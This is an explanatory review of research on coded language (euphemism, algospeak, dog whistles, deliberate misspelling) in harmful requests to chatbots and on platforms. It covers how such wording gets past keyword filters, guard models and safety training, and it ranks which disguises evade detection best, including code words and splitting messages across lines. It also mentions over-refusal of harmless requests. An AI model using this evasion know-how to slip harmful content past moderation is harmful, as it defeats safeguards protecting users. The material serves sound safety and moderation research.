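# Euphemism, algospeak and coded slang in harmful requests to language models

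## What coded language is and how a model comes to refuse

Coded language is wording that disguises its intended meaning or means something other than what it literally says. A *coded term* is a single word or phrase of this kind. People use coded language to talk about drugs, violence, sex and hatred, sometimes to keep outsiders from understanding and sometimes to keep automated moderators from removing their posts. The same terms appear in requests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but a model may answer a coded request that it would decline in standard wording.

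"Where can a fourteen-year-old buy marijuana?" and "Where can a fourteen-year-old buy pot?" mean the same thing to most English speakers, so a safeguard (any mechanism that keeps a model from giving harmful help) should treat them alike. To catch the first question, a safeguard only has to connect "marijuana" with a drug and the drug with a child. To catch the second, it also has to identify which meaning of "pot" the speaker intends, because "Where can a fourteen-year-old buy a pot for her lilies?" is harmless and should get a plain answer. Blocking every use of "pot" would stop the gardening question along with the drug question, and ignoring the word would let both through.

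### Kinds of coded term

The kinds of coded language differ in two ways. The first is whether the term is a real word with an innocent meaning, which determines how much a machine can tell from the term alone. The second is whether the speaker wants outsiders to understand it, which affects how likely its meaning is to appear in public text, where a model could have learned it.

In everyday English, *euphemisms* include polite phrases such as "passed away", which everyone understands. Research on moderation uses the word more narrowly. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) define euphemisms as ordinary-sounding words with a secret meaning in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. Their examples include "pot" and "heater". "Heater" can mean a household appliance or a firearm. They note that a human moderator can usually tell that somebody is using a word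 euphemistically without knowing what it stands for.

*Slang* is the informal vocabulary of a group, and it carries information about who is speaking. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this tie to social identity with "blazing", which means excellent in the United States and angry in Britain. Slang need not have an innocent second meaning. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a detector for drug jargon, classes "fent" as slang because it means fentanyl and has no benign use, but treats "speed" and "pot" as euphemisms because they also have innocent meanings. Anyone who maintains a safeguard can therefore put "fent" on a list and expect nearly every match to be relevant, while "speed" has to be checked in context each time.

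*Algospeak* combines "algorithm" and "speak". *Stronger Together* (Wong, 2025) gives the examples "unalive" for kill or suicide and "seggs" for sex. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) formally defines algospeak as deliberately changing the form of a message so that its intended audience can still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. Algospeak is therefore meant to exclude machines while including as many people as possible, whereas older secret vocabularies were meant to keep other people out. Fillies and colleagues reserve "coded language" for wording so heavily altered that most people can no longer follow it, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

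*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) describes a *dog whistle* as an expression that conveys one meaning to the general public and a second, often hateful, meaning to an in-group. "Cosmopolitan", for example, means "worldly" to most listeners and "Jewish" to some antisemites. The innocent meaning lets the speaker deny having meant anything else. A dog whistle stops working when outsiders recognize the second meaning. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough, and critics soon publicly called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that in congressional speeches, very conservative speakers used Horton's name first, but more liberal speakers soon took it up, and by then it no longer worked as a dog whistle.

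*Deliberate misspelling* is more a technique than a vocabulary. Song and colleagues give the example "cokaine", which any reader understands at once but an exact search for "cocaine" misses. A misspelling meant to get past moderation, such as "seggs", is also algospeak, and Fillies and colleagues count altered spelling among seven algospeak strategies.

| Kind | Example | Innocent meaning of its own? | Does the speaker want outsiders to understand? |
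|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | pot, speed | Yes | Usually not |
| Slang with no innocent use | fent | No | Often indifferent; the word belongs to a group |
| Algospeak | unalive, seggs | Sometimes; some forms are invented, others are ordinary words in a new role | Yes, if they are people |
| Dog whistle | cosmopolitan | Usually | Only the innocent meaning |
| Deliberate misspelling | cokaine | Only if the new spelling happens to be another word | Usually |

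The boundaries are loose, and terms move across them. Few adults now miss the drug sense of "pot," but software still has trouble with the word because it also means a cooking pot.

### Where the request gets read

A request to a commercial chatbot may pass several safeguards, and they do not all read it in the same way.

The simplest safeguard is a *keyword filter*, a list of forbidden words with a rule for what happens when one of them appears. It can check the request before the model receives it or the reply after the model writes it. It compares strings of characters and ignores their meaning. Zhu and colleagues grant that ban lists are easy to build and set a clear policy, but they call the approach "hopeless" for common words with a second meaning. People who want to evade a list also notice each new entry and invent a replacement. Song and colleagues describe how a list of drug terms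 misses "cokaine" and flags "speed" in a sentence about quickness.

A *guard model*, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, is a separate classifier that labels a request, a reply or both as safe or unsafe. Because it takes in the whole text, it can in principle use the words around "pot" to work out which meaning is intended. How far it does so depends on its training. Wong fine-tuned an older kind of language model on roughly 25,000 labelled tweets to detect hate speech, then ran it on posts from New Zealand. The words it flagged as hate speech included "bugger", "staggering" and "digger", which share sequences of letters with slurs in the training data. This was a research classifier for social media, not a guard for a chatbot, but it suggests that a classifier can react to spelling rather than meaning even when it learns from examples instead of a list of banned words.

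The model that writes the answer comes next. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and picks up vocabulary of every register. Pretraining doesn't give it a consistent habit of declining requests. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in *safety training*, to decline harmful requests. They usually do this by adjusting the pretrained model using judgements, from people or another AI system, about which replies are better.

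Safety training produces *refusal*, a reply in which the model says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Models use stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" so often when refusing that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures refusal by searching replies for them. A model generates a refusal as it does any other reply, by processing the request, and doesn't consult a list.

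How readily a model refuses varies with the subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports how often models withheld what users asked for in each of Llama Guard 3's 14 harm categories, excluding refusals that came from the surrounding service. Pooled across models, the rate was about 95% for violent crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm, but 47% for specialized advice. So when a model answers a coded request, it might have answered the plain version too. Only comparing the two wordings can show whether the code made the difference.

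Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. This tends to involve the reverse of a euphemism, an alarming word used in an innocent sense. Zhao and colleagues give the example "How to kill the lights in my room?"

The main model and the guard model are trained on different data, and the filter is not trained at all, so the three can treat the same sentence differently. This is dangerous when the main model can interpret a coded term that the filter and guard model miss.

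### Mismatched generalization

The best-known explanation of why a safety-trained model answers requests in unusual wording is *mismatched generalization*, described in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a request arrives in a form that the model learned to read in pretraining but never learned to refuse, the model answers it as it would any other request. One of the paper's examples only replaces "steal" with "pilfer".

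Wei and colleagues also proposed a second cause, *competing objectives*, in which a prompt's wording brings the model's training to be helpful into conflict with its training to be safe. A coded term by itself doesn't create this conflict. It changes the wording of the request but not its meaning, so mismatched generalization is the natural candidate for explaining slang and euphemism.

The hypothesis has two parts when applied to slang. The first is that pretraining covers slang widely, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. Sun and colleagues collected sentences from film subtitles, had annotators mark the slang, and tested whether models could identify the sentences that contained it. GPT-4, with no special training for the task, reached an F1 score of 84.4 out of 100 (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms). Detecting slang is easier than stating what it means, and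 film dialogue differs from the language used in drug markets. But the result is consistent with pretraining data that included a lot of informal English.

The second half, that safety training covers slang thinly, is harder to check because the leading developers do not publish their safety training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly for closed models. Later writers have mostly repeated the idea. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it part of a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for such failures are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates it as overfitting, saying that safety training uses relatively little data and that the model learns the patterns in that data too closely.

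A disguise may also be less effective the closer it is to ordinary writing. The most striking case in *Jailbroken* involved requests in a computer encoding that hardly anybody uses in conversation, so safety training plausibly left it out. Ordinary users write slang all the time, and some of it is presumably in the examples that developers train on. The same study offers slight evidence that disguises close to normal spelling do less. When letters were replaced with look-alike digits and symbols, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 9% of 32 test prompts, against 3% in plain wording, a difference of only two prompts. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers in either form. Both models are long superseded, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they are a reason not to assume that every departure from standard English defeats a refusal.

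More capable models are not automatically safer against coded requests. GPT-4 decoded and answered an encoded request that GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided answering only because it could not decode it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot flag a request it cannot decode.

### Two ways to fail

A safeguard can fail because it does not recognize what a coded term means, and the consequences depend on where this happens. If the main model takes "pot" to mean cookware, it directs the user to a kitchen shop, which is useless but harmless. If a guard model makes that mistake and the main model does not, the user receives the harmful answer. If someone in distress writes "unalive" and the model does not understand the term, it may offer no support.

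A model can have a low harm rate, the share of replies that a judge scores as harmful, because it refuses requests or because it doesn't understand them. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which varied the language of requests, not their slang, classified the replies models gave when they did not call an outside tool. For the two largest open models, about 96% of these replies were refusals. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, only 22% of these replies to requests in Lao were refusals, and the rest showed that it could not read the language or had misunderstood the request.

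In the other failure, the model recognizes the harmful meaning but does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues have evidence that recognition can occur without refusal. They examined the internal states of three open models of seven to eight billion parameters at two points: the end of the user's request and the end of the full prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the request. At the first point, harmful requests that a model went on to answer mostly resembled harmful requests it refused. At the second, they resembled harmless requests it accepted. The researchers tested openly harmful requests and established jailbreak methods, not slang. To find out which failure a coded term causes, researchers have to measure recognition and refusal on the same term and calculate how often the model answers when it recognizes the meaning.

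## How speakers disguise words and still get understood

Whether a safeguard recognizes a coded term depends partly on how far the term is from the ordinary word. "K1ll" is one character away from "kill", so any reader can understand it, and a keyword filter will catch it once somebody adds the spelling to its list. A teapot emoji used in place of "kill" will get past the list, but only readers who already know the code will understand it. Speakers who want to reach an audience without being blocked need a wording between these two.

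### A model of the trade-off

Fillies and colleagues model this choice using the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark, who treated conversation as something speakers and listeners do together. Clark separated *addressees*, whom the speaker wants to reach, from *bystanders*, who only overhear. On a social media platform, other users are the addressees and the moderation algorithm is a bystander. Addressees can cope with more alteration when they have more *common ground* with the speaker, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. A group that has joked in the same invented spellings for a year can read posts that a newcomer can't understand. A message that takes effort to work out will also reach fewer readers.

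In the model, the speaker knows about the algorithm and wants as many people as possible to understand. This fits someone spreading a rumour on a large platform better than it fits two people arranging a sale, who only need to understand each other.

Understandability, U, is the share of readers in a given community who recover the meaning. Detectability, D, is the probability that the moderation system flags the message. Fillies and colleagues propose that both fall along an S-shaped curve as the amount of alteration, d, increases. For understandability the curve is:

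U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(α(d − β)))

Here β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers no longer understand the meaning, and α sets how sharply understanding drops around that point. β increases with common ground. Fillies and colleagues call the halfway point the *Majority Understandable Modulation*. They classify heavily altered wording below this point as algospeak, and wording beyond it as "coded language" in their narrower sense.

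The best level of disguise, d, for the speaker maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)), the share of readers who understand the message multiplied by the chance that it escapes detection. This product is close to zero for plain wording, which the algorithm catches, and for gibberish, which nobody understands. Fillies and colleagues expect the best value to lie just short of the point where most readers lose the meaning.

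When a request goes to a chatbot, the main model becomes the addressee, and the keyword filter and the guard model are bystanders. A user who wants a harmful answer must therefore keep the request clear enough for the main model to decode.

### The experiment

Fillies and colleagues tested the model on misinformation about COVID-19, a subject where it is fairly easy to establish what is false. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words and checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o classed each one as misinformation. GPT-4o then identified the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification. A researcher altered those words by hand at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence, starting with the most influential word and adding roughly one more at each level.

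The researcher repeated this with seven strategies:

- misspelling a word so that the result is not a word
- misspelling it so that the result is a different real word
- abbreviating it
- replacing it with an emoji
- paraphrasing it
- putting an unrelated word in its place (a code word)
- respelling it by sound, as in "Kovit" for "Covid"

Twenty sentences, seven strategies and five levels make 700 altered sentences.

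Seven language models then did two tasks. In the detection task, they judged whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the reconstruction task, they tried to restore each altered word, and Fillies and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original. The seven, which newer flagship models have since overtaken, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

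More alteration generally made both detection and reconstruction harder. Detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction in 33. Fillies and colleagues concluded that the choice of strategy mattered more than the choice of model.

### Code words, worked through

Code words gave the steepest losses. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted share of sentences that the model failed to flag, after a speaker replaced m words, is:

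miss rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.48(m − 2.71)))

The model misses half the sentences at 2.71 replaced words, the midpoint of the curve. With one replaced word, the exponent is −1.48 × (1 − 2.71), or about 2.53. Since exp(2.53) is about 12.6, the miss rate is 1/(1 + 12.6), or about 7%. Reconstruction follows a curve of the same shape that falls much sooner and more steeply, with its midpoint at 0.85 words.

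| Words replaced | Sentences not flagged (fitted) | Replaced words reconstructed (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | under 1% |
| 3 | 61% | under 1% |
| 4 | 87% | under 1% |
| 5 | 97% | under 1% |

The fitted values differ somewhat from the observed ones. Fillies and colleagues report that about 80% of sentences with four code words escaped detection and that the model reconstructed about 40% of code words when a sentence had only one. They also give a second value for the detection midpoint, 3.70. With that midpoint and the same slope, the miss rate at four code words would be only 61%, so 2.71 fits the observed 80% better.

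When a sentence contained two code words, GPT-4o-mini could restore almost none of them, yet it still flagged about three quarters of the sentences, probably because the remaining words revealed the meaning. One sentence claims that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen and kills the wearer. If a speaker replaces "brain" and "die", "mask" and "oxygen" remain, and few true sentences combine them in that way. A safeguard can therefore act correctly on a code word it doesn't recognize, as long as the speaker leaves enough of the context undisguised. A speaker who replaces four words has usually disguised the context as well.

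The experiment can't rule out that the models treat any strange sentence about COVID-19 as suspect, because all 20 original sentences were misinformation and the researchers did not alter any true sentences for comparison. A model that did this would score well on the test but would also flag many harmless posts. Differences between the models give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the best at reconstructing code words, but they missed half the sentences after only about 1.7 replacements. The small Llama model reconstructed fewer code words but did not miss half the sentences until 2.7 replacements. If detection depended on decoding, the better decoders should have tolerated more replacements. The comparison needs some care, because the reconstruction midpoints reported for the Mistral and Qwen models match to four decimal places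 on five of the seven strategies, which looks like a copying error.

Multiplying the two fitted curves gives the chance that readers understand a message and it goes undetected. If readers know no more than GPT-4o-mini does, that chance is about 2% with one code word (30% × 7%) and lower with two. Code words are useful only when readers have learned them beforehand. If a community knows the whole code, its members still understand messages with four replaced words, and 87% of those messages get through. This effect of common ground in the model may explain why code words are common in groups that talk often and work poorly with strangers.

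### Misspelling and the other strategies

The midpoints for GPT-4o-mini differ by strategy. The first column of numbers gives how many words a speaker has to alter before half the sentences escape detection, and the second gives how many before the model can restore only half of the altered words.

| Strategy | Half the sentences escape at | Half the altered words are lost at |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that is not a word | not within five words | not within five words |
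| Respelling by sound | 5.2 | not within five words |
| Misspelling that is another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.85 |

Ordinary misspellings stayed readable and did little to hide the sentence. Even at the highest level, GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of the sentences whose misspelled words were not real words. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to familiar conventions, such as "@" for "a" and "3" for "e", which models have seen many times. Respelling by sound was somewhat more effective, with a fitted miss rate of 46% at five words.

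People are also good at reading misspelled words. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025), a research survey, describes how readers cope with shuffled inner letters and with look-alike characters such as the zero in "cl0sed". The survey also cites studies in which language software handled misspellings badly, which seems to conflict with the COVID-19 result. But those studies date from 2021 or earlier, and many tested translation systems and classifiers much weaker than GPT-4o-mini.

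A misspelling is weak evidence of what the writer intended. Sperduti and Moreo note that people make plain mistakes, but also stretch "wow" for emphasis and vary their spelling to mark a region or a group. Correcting all spelling automatically would remove some disguises, but it would also remove these signs of emphasis and identity, and pairs such as "labor" and "labour" have no single correct form.

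Of the strategies in the table, a misspelling that is also a real word, such as "corn" for "porn", gives the speaker the best combination of avoiding detection and being understood. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o-mini misses 75% of the sentences at five altered words but still reconstructs 47% of the words, although the reconstruction curve fits the data only moderately.

The figure for paraphrase is low partly because of the scoring. A model that understood a paraphrase perfectly could still answer with a synonym of the original word, which would probably fail the 95% similarity test. Fillies and colleagues define understanding as recovering particular words, which is a stricter standard than grasping the general meaning.

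The larger limitation is that the experiment used language models as readers instead of people. It covered one subject, in English, with only 20 base sentences and six points on each curve (five levels plus the unaltered text). A researcher also invented the alterations, whereas real algospeak spreads because readers pick it up. The experiment supports the general shape of the trade-off and the ranking of code words against misspellings, but the exact midpoints would probably change with another subject or human readers.

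### What people do on real platforms

Klug and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, report on 19 interviews that they and Ella Steen conducted in June and July 2022 with TikTok creators living in the United States, Britain and Canada. All the creators had used algospeak in their videos. They said they were disguising harmless material, such as sex education, because they expected the platform to remove it by mistake.

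TikTok notified these creators of some violations, but several suspected that it also hid videos without telling them, a practice known as shadowbanning. A few others doubted this, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". The interviews are good evidence of why people alter their wording but weak evidence of what TikTok actually detected, because they record what 19 people believed about a system they could not inspect.

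Seven of the 19 interviewees had come to think that written algospeak was futile, or soon would be, and preferred new forms. One had switched from altered words to emoji after concluding that TikTok could work out the words. Another relied on gestures, reasoning that a moderation system was unlikely to block a man for widening his eyes and nodding at the camera. Klug later gave the same account in an interview for *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, saying that "the platform learns" and that people then move on to new codes, images or gestures. TikTok recognized some terms by June 2022. When the interviewers searched the app for 70 known examples of algospeak, three searches returned a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline instead of videos.

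Both curves in the model move over time. U rises as readers get used to a disguise, and D rises as the platform learns to detect it. A speaker who switches to a new form resets both, and has to hope that the audience learns it before the algorithm does. The formula leaves out the effort of switching. One creator complained of spending more time dodging the moderation system than making "content that is genuine and helpful".

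Players on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, can see within seconds whether a wording has failed, because Roblox replaces text it considers unsafe with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) and two colleagues recorded public chat from four games in 2024 and 2025. They extracted about two million messages from 105,214 users, and Roblox had masked part or all of about 4% of those messages. The team then read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages, to see how they responded to the masking.

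Many of them tried again, most often by splitting a message over several lines. One user, after Roblox had masked a whole message, typed a wish to die in fragments, and enough of them got through for the meaning to be clear. Others reworded the sentence, wrote numbers out as words, or changed the spelling. Some swapped letters for look-alike symbols, as in "n@me". Some used code words, but every instance the team found was an insult, usually cut down to a letter or two, which readers could work out from the lines before it.

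A few users openly tested the filter. One asked whether the others had a certain chat app, but Roblox masked the app's name. The user tried an abbreviation, remarked on the masking, and finally described how the name began and ended.

Splitting a message across several lines is close to ideal for the speaker, because the words barely change and other players easily join the lines as they read. A system that checks each message separately processes only harmless fragments. The trade-off model doesn't account for this tactic because it measures alteration within a single text. Kaushik and Hasan infer from such cases that Roblox moderates largely one message at a time, although they could only observe the system from outside.

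We can't estimate how common these techniques are from these 94 users, because the team chose people whose messages Roblox had repeatedly masked and stopped reading when new cases no longer revealed new techniques. Character recognition from video also introduces errors, which matter in a study of odd spellings.

The nearest evidence on how often speakers disguise words comes from Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese short-video apps. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 1,755 videos as potentially harmful to teenagers, in categories that included self-injury and dangerous stunts. At least 11.05% of these videos, or about 194, used coded terms in the title, captions, on-screen text or speech. The annotators found 13 types of jargon, including milder ones such as "nine-tailed fox", which means having many ear piercings. Irrelevant slogans,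 piles of emoji or visual effects obscured the harmful signal in 23.36% of the videos, some of which may also have used coded terms.

The 11.05% figure is a minimum for this sample, since it counts only the jargon that annotators recognized. It doesn't measure how much a teenager would see in an ordinary feed. Zhou and colleagues gathered recurring terms from harmful videos, searched for them, had simulated teenage accounts follow the creators they found, and collected what the apps recommended to those accounts. Starting from recurring terms may well have brought in more videos with coded wording than a random draw would have.

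Zhou and colleagues also state that disguised videos were more likely to stay online, and that the apps often removed undisguised ones within a month. They give no separate survival figures for the two groups, but their overall figures suggest that any difference on Kwai was small. On Kwai, 95.9% of the harmful videos found in December 2025 were still available a month later. If those videos used the two kinds of disguise about as often as the annotated sample did, at least 65% of them had no disguise. Even if all the removed videos were undisguised, Kwai removed only about 6% of its undisguised harmful videos in the first month. On Douyin, where 83.3% of the videos survived, the same calculation gives at most about 25%.

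## How well models recover coded meanings

The obvious way to test whether a model recognizes a coded term is to ask it what the term means. The answer depends on how much surrounding text the prompt includes and whether the question hints at a second meaning.

### A hundred difficult messages

Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, tested two models on real Discord conversations linked to cybercrime. An earlier team had collected about 1.28 million messages in October 2023 from 55 servers, which it found using keywords such as "drug" and "scam". One researcher on the new study then picked 100 of these messages that looked hard to interpret because of slang, coded terms, abbreviations or references that only the community would know. For 73 of them, Wiktionary lacked the relevant meaning of at least one term.

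Three graduate students trained in language processing wrote down what each message meant in three stages. They first saw the message alone, then the 20 messages before it and the 20 after it. In the last stage, they could use the channel's whole history, web searches, online dictionaries and a language model running on a local machine. The students then agreed on one reading of each message, and these readings became the reference after an information security expert reviewed them.

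The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Each model explained every message in one sentence, once from the message alone and once with the same 40 surrounding messages. The prompt did not mention crime or slang. Three other students then compared each reading with the reference and classed it by majority vote as a match, a partial match or a mismatch.

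| Reader | Material available | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | Message alone | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| People (average of three) | 40 surrounding messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| People (average of three) | Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message alone | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 surrounding messages | 41 | 32 | 27 |
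| GPT-OSS-120B | Message alone | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40 surrounding messages | 58 | 23 | 19 |

Model size made little difference when the models were given only the message. The gap was four matches in 100, which could easily be chance. It grew to 17 when the surrounding conversation was included, which suggests that the larger model's main advantage was better use of context rather than a wider vocabulary of coded terms. This reading is tentative because the team ran each model only once per message, with random sampling.

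Both models did far better than the students given the same material, but the study's design widened the gap. A person chose the messages because they looked hard, which lowers human scores more directly than it lowers the models'. The students were outsiders to these communities and wrote their interpretations of the English messages in Japanese. They could also answer "unknown", while the models' instructions didn't offer that option. The result is good evidence that the models know more of this vocabulary than educated outsiders do, but the study didn't compare them with the people who wrote the messages.

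The students' final score of 62.7 is not comparable with the models' scores, because by then the students had the full history, the web and a language model, while the models had 40 messages and no search. The same three students later wrote the reference, so their own answers helped shape the standard. Their rise from 5.3 is still evidence that much of the meaning lay outside the nearby conversation.

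The students who judged the readings agreed only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores also don't measure how often a model would understand criminal chat in general, because the team deliberately left out the easy messages.

### Altered spellings and literal readings

The models sometimes decoded altered spellings, such as "m3th0d" for "method", when they had enough context. This agrees with the COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini restored misspelled words much more reliably than code words.

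Models had more trouble with coded terms that have a plausible literal meaning. In one message, an everyday phrase stood for child sexual abuse material, and the model explained the message as a question about a video on the phrase's ordinary subject. An ordinary phrase, unlike an odd spelling, doesn't show the reader that there is something to decode.

A literal reading can miss the part of a message that a safeguard needs to catch. In a mismatch that Okatsu and colleagues give as an example, the reference reading is that the speaker is urging friends to smoke cannabis on a Friday night. The rejected reading is that the speaker is telling them to wake up and enjoy the weekend. That reading gets the mood right but misses the drug use, so a guard model that read the message this way would find nothing to flag.

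Abbreviations known only within one community also misled the models. In "How much djs left?", "djs" meant the Australian department store David Jones, but the model took it for something to do with discounts. Okatsu and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so we don't know what share of the failures were literal readings.

Other models have handled double meanings well. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets from September 2022. One test used all 5,895 tweets in the sample that contained "smack", which usually means to hit but is also an old name for heroin. Only 28 of the tweets were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of them and flagged five others, all of which the human annotator had marked as unclear. Gemini found 27 but flagged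 45 others.

Models' F1 scores for identifying drug-related tweets containing "smack", on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.540 for Gemini to 0.862 for GPT-5. For a fentanyl nickname that is also a cosmetics brand, scores ranged from 0.824 to 0.972. Treating every tweet containing the word as drug-related, as a simple keyword filter would, scored 0.009 for "smack" and 0.126 for the fentanyl nickname.

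These models are larger than the two in the Discord study, and "smack" is far better documented than the private vocabulary of a Discord server. The question was also easier. Carpenter and colleagues told each model it was an expert in online slang and asked whether each tweet referred to opioid use, so the model only had to choose between two senses, one of which the question supplied. A guard model that checks text against a drugs category gets a similar hint. The main model receives a coded request without one, which is closer to the Discord test.

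### Coded complaints in Chinese

Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied coded language in Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, where reviewers were often hiding complaints rather than crimes. The phrase in the title is a pun on "bu hao chi" ("not tasty"), which, said quickly, sounds like "bao chi", literally "newspaper eat". A Chinese speaker can work out the warning, but an English translation of the review makes no sense.

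The benchmark has 7,744 reviews, of which 900 contain coded language. Wan and colleagues sorted the codes into seven classes: two kinds of homophone, phonetic spelling, emoji, look-alike characters, sound-based puns across languages, and ciphers with no clear literal meaning. They gave five models a definition and examples, then asked them which reviews contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1 score, 0.78, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.77 and GPT-5-mini at 0.74. The two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.56 and 0.46.

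Gemini found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged had no code. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where coded reviews are rarer. Wan and colleagues found code in only 19 (0.35%) of 5,391 restaurant reviews that they had not preselected. The published scores imply that Gemini flagged about 6% of uncoded reviews. At those rates, only about one in 20 flagged reviews would be coded. The true share may be higher, since some of the benchmark's uncoded reviews were included because they resembled coded ones.

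A model can detect a code without knowing what it means. Wan and colleagues came closer to testing whether models understood the meaning with a second task, in which models predicted how many stars the reviewer gave. They tested each coded review in its original form, with the coded words masked, and with the coded words replaced by their plain meaning. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better, and a model that was one star off on every review would score 1.

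| Model | Coded words left in | Coded words masked | Plain meaning put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

DeepSeek predicted much worse when the coded words were blanked out and no better when they were translated, so it was probably decoding most of what mattered. GPT-5-mini predicted about as well with blanks as with the coded words, but improved with the translation. The small models did worse with the coded words than with blanks, as we would expect if the literal meanings misled them. Gemini scored about the same on all three versions, so we can infer little from its scores about decoding.

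Wan and colleagues emphasize that every model made larger errors on coded reviews than on uncoded ones. The codes explain little of this gap for DeepSeek. Even with the plain meaning supplied, its error on coded reviews was 0.82, compared with 0.47 on uncoded ones, so the coded reviews were harder to rate for other reasons. Many codes are also irrelevant to the rating. The most frequent, which appears 102 times, is a playful spelling of a common grammatical particle.

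The two homophone classes allow a rough check on how a literal double meaning affects the models. One class contains real phrases, such as the words for "fried chicken" used to mean "super", and the other contains strings that make no sense as written, such as "grey often" for "very". When the models had to name the kind of code in each review, real phrases were harder for two of the three larger models. DeepSeek had an F1 score of 0.47 on real phrases and 0.59 on nonsense strings, and Gemini had 0.59 and 0.70. GPT-5-mini scored higher on real phrases, with 0.63 compared with 0.59. Naming a kind of code is only indirect evidence of understanding it.

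### How much a hint helps

A hint already made a large difference in 2023, when Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They had compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly from American politics, using academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. Each entry gives the hidden meaning, the in-group that uses the term and a real example. Racist, transphobic and antisemitic terms are the most common, with more than 70 entries each.

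Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain 480 forms of dog whistles, using 12 different prompts for each. Some prompts defined "dog whistle" first, and some asked what the term "secretly" means. With neither hint, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. This rose to 29.6% with the word "secretly", 43.7% with a definition, and 54.3% with both. Across all the prompts, it explained 80.3% of the dog whistles at least once. GPT-3 evidently had information about many terms that it did not produce without a hint.

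GPT-3 also recognized some kinds of terms in the glossary more often than others. It gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers about terms from formal or offline speech, such as "family values", but in 29.4% of answers about terms from informal online use. The rate was 53.2% for racist dog whistles and 22.9% for transphobic ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included fewer texts from transphobic communities, and that many transphobic terms were recent. The model may also have learned some meanings from articles that exposed them, in which case it would do best on terms that were already much less secret.

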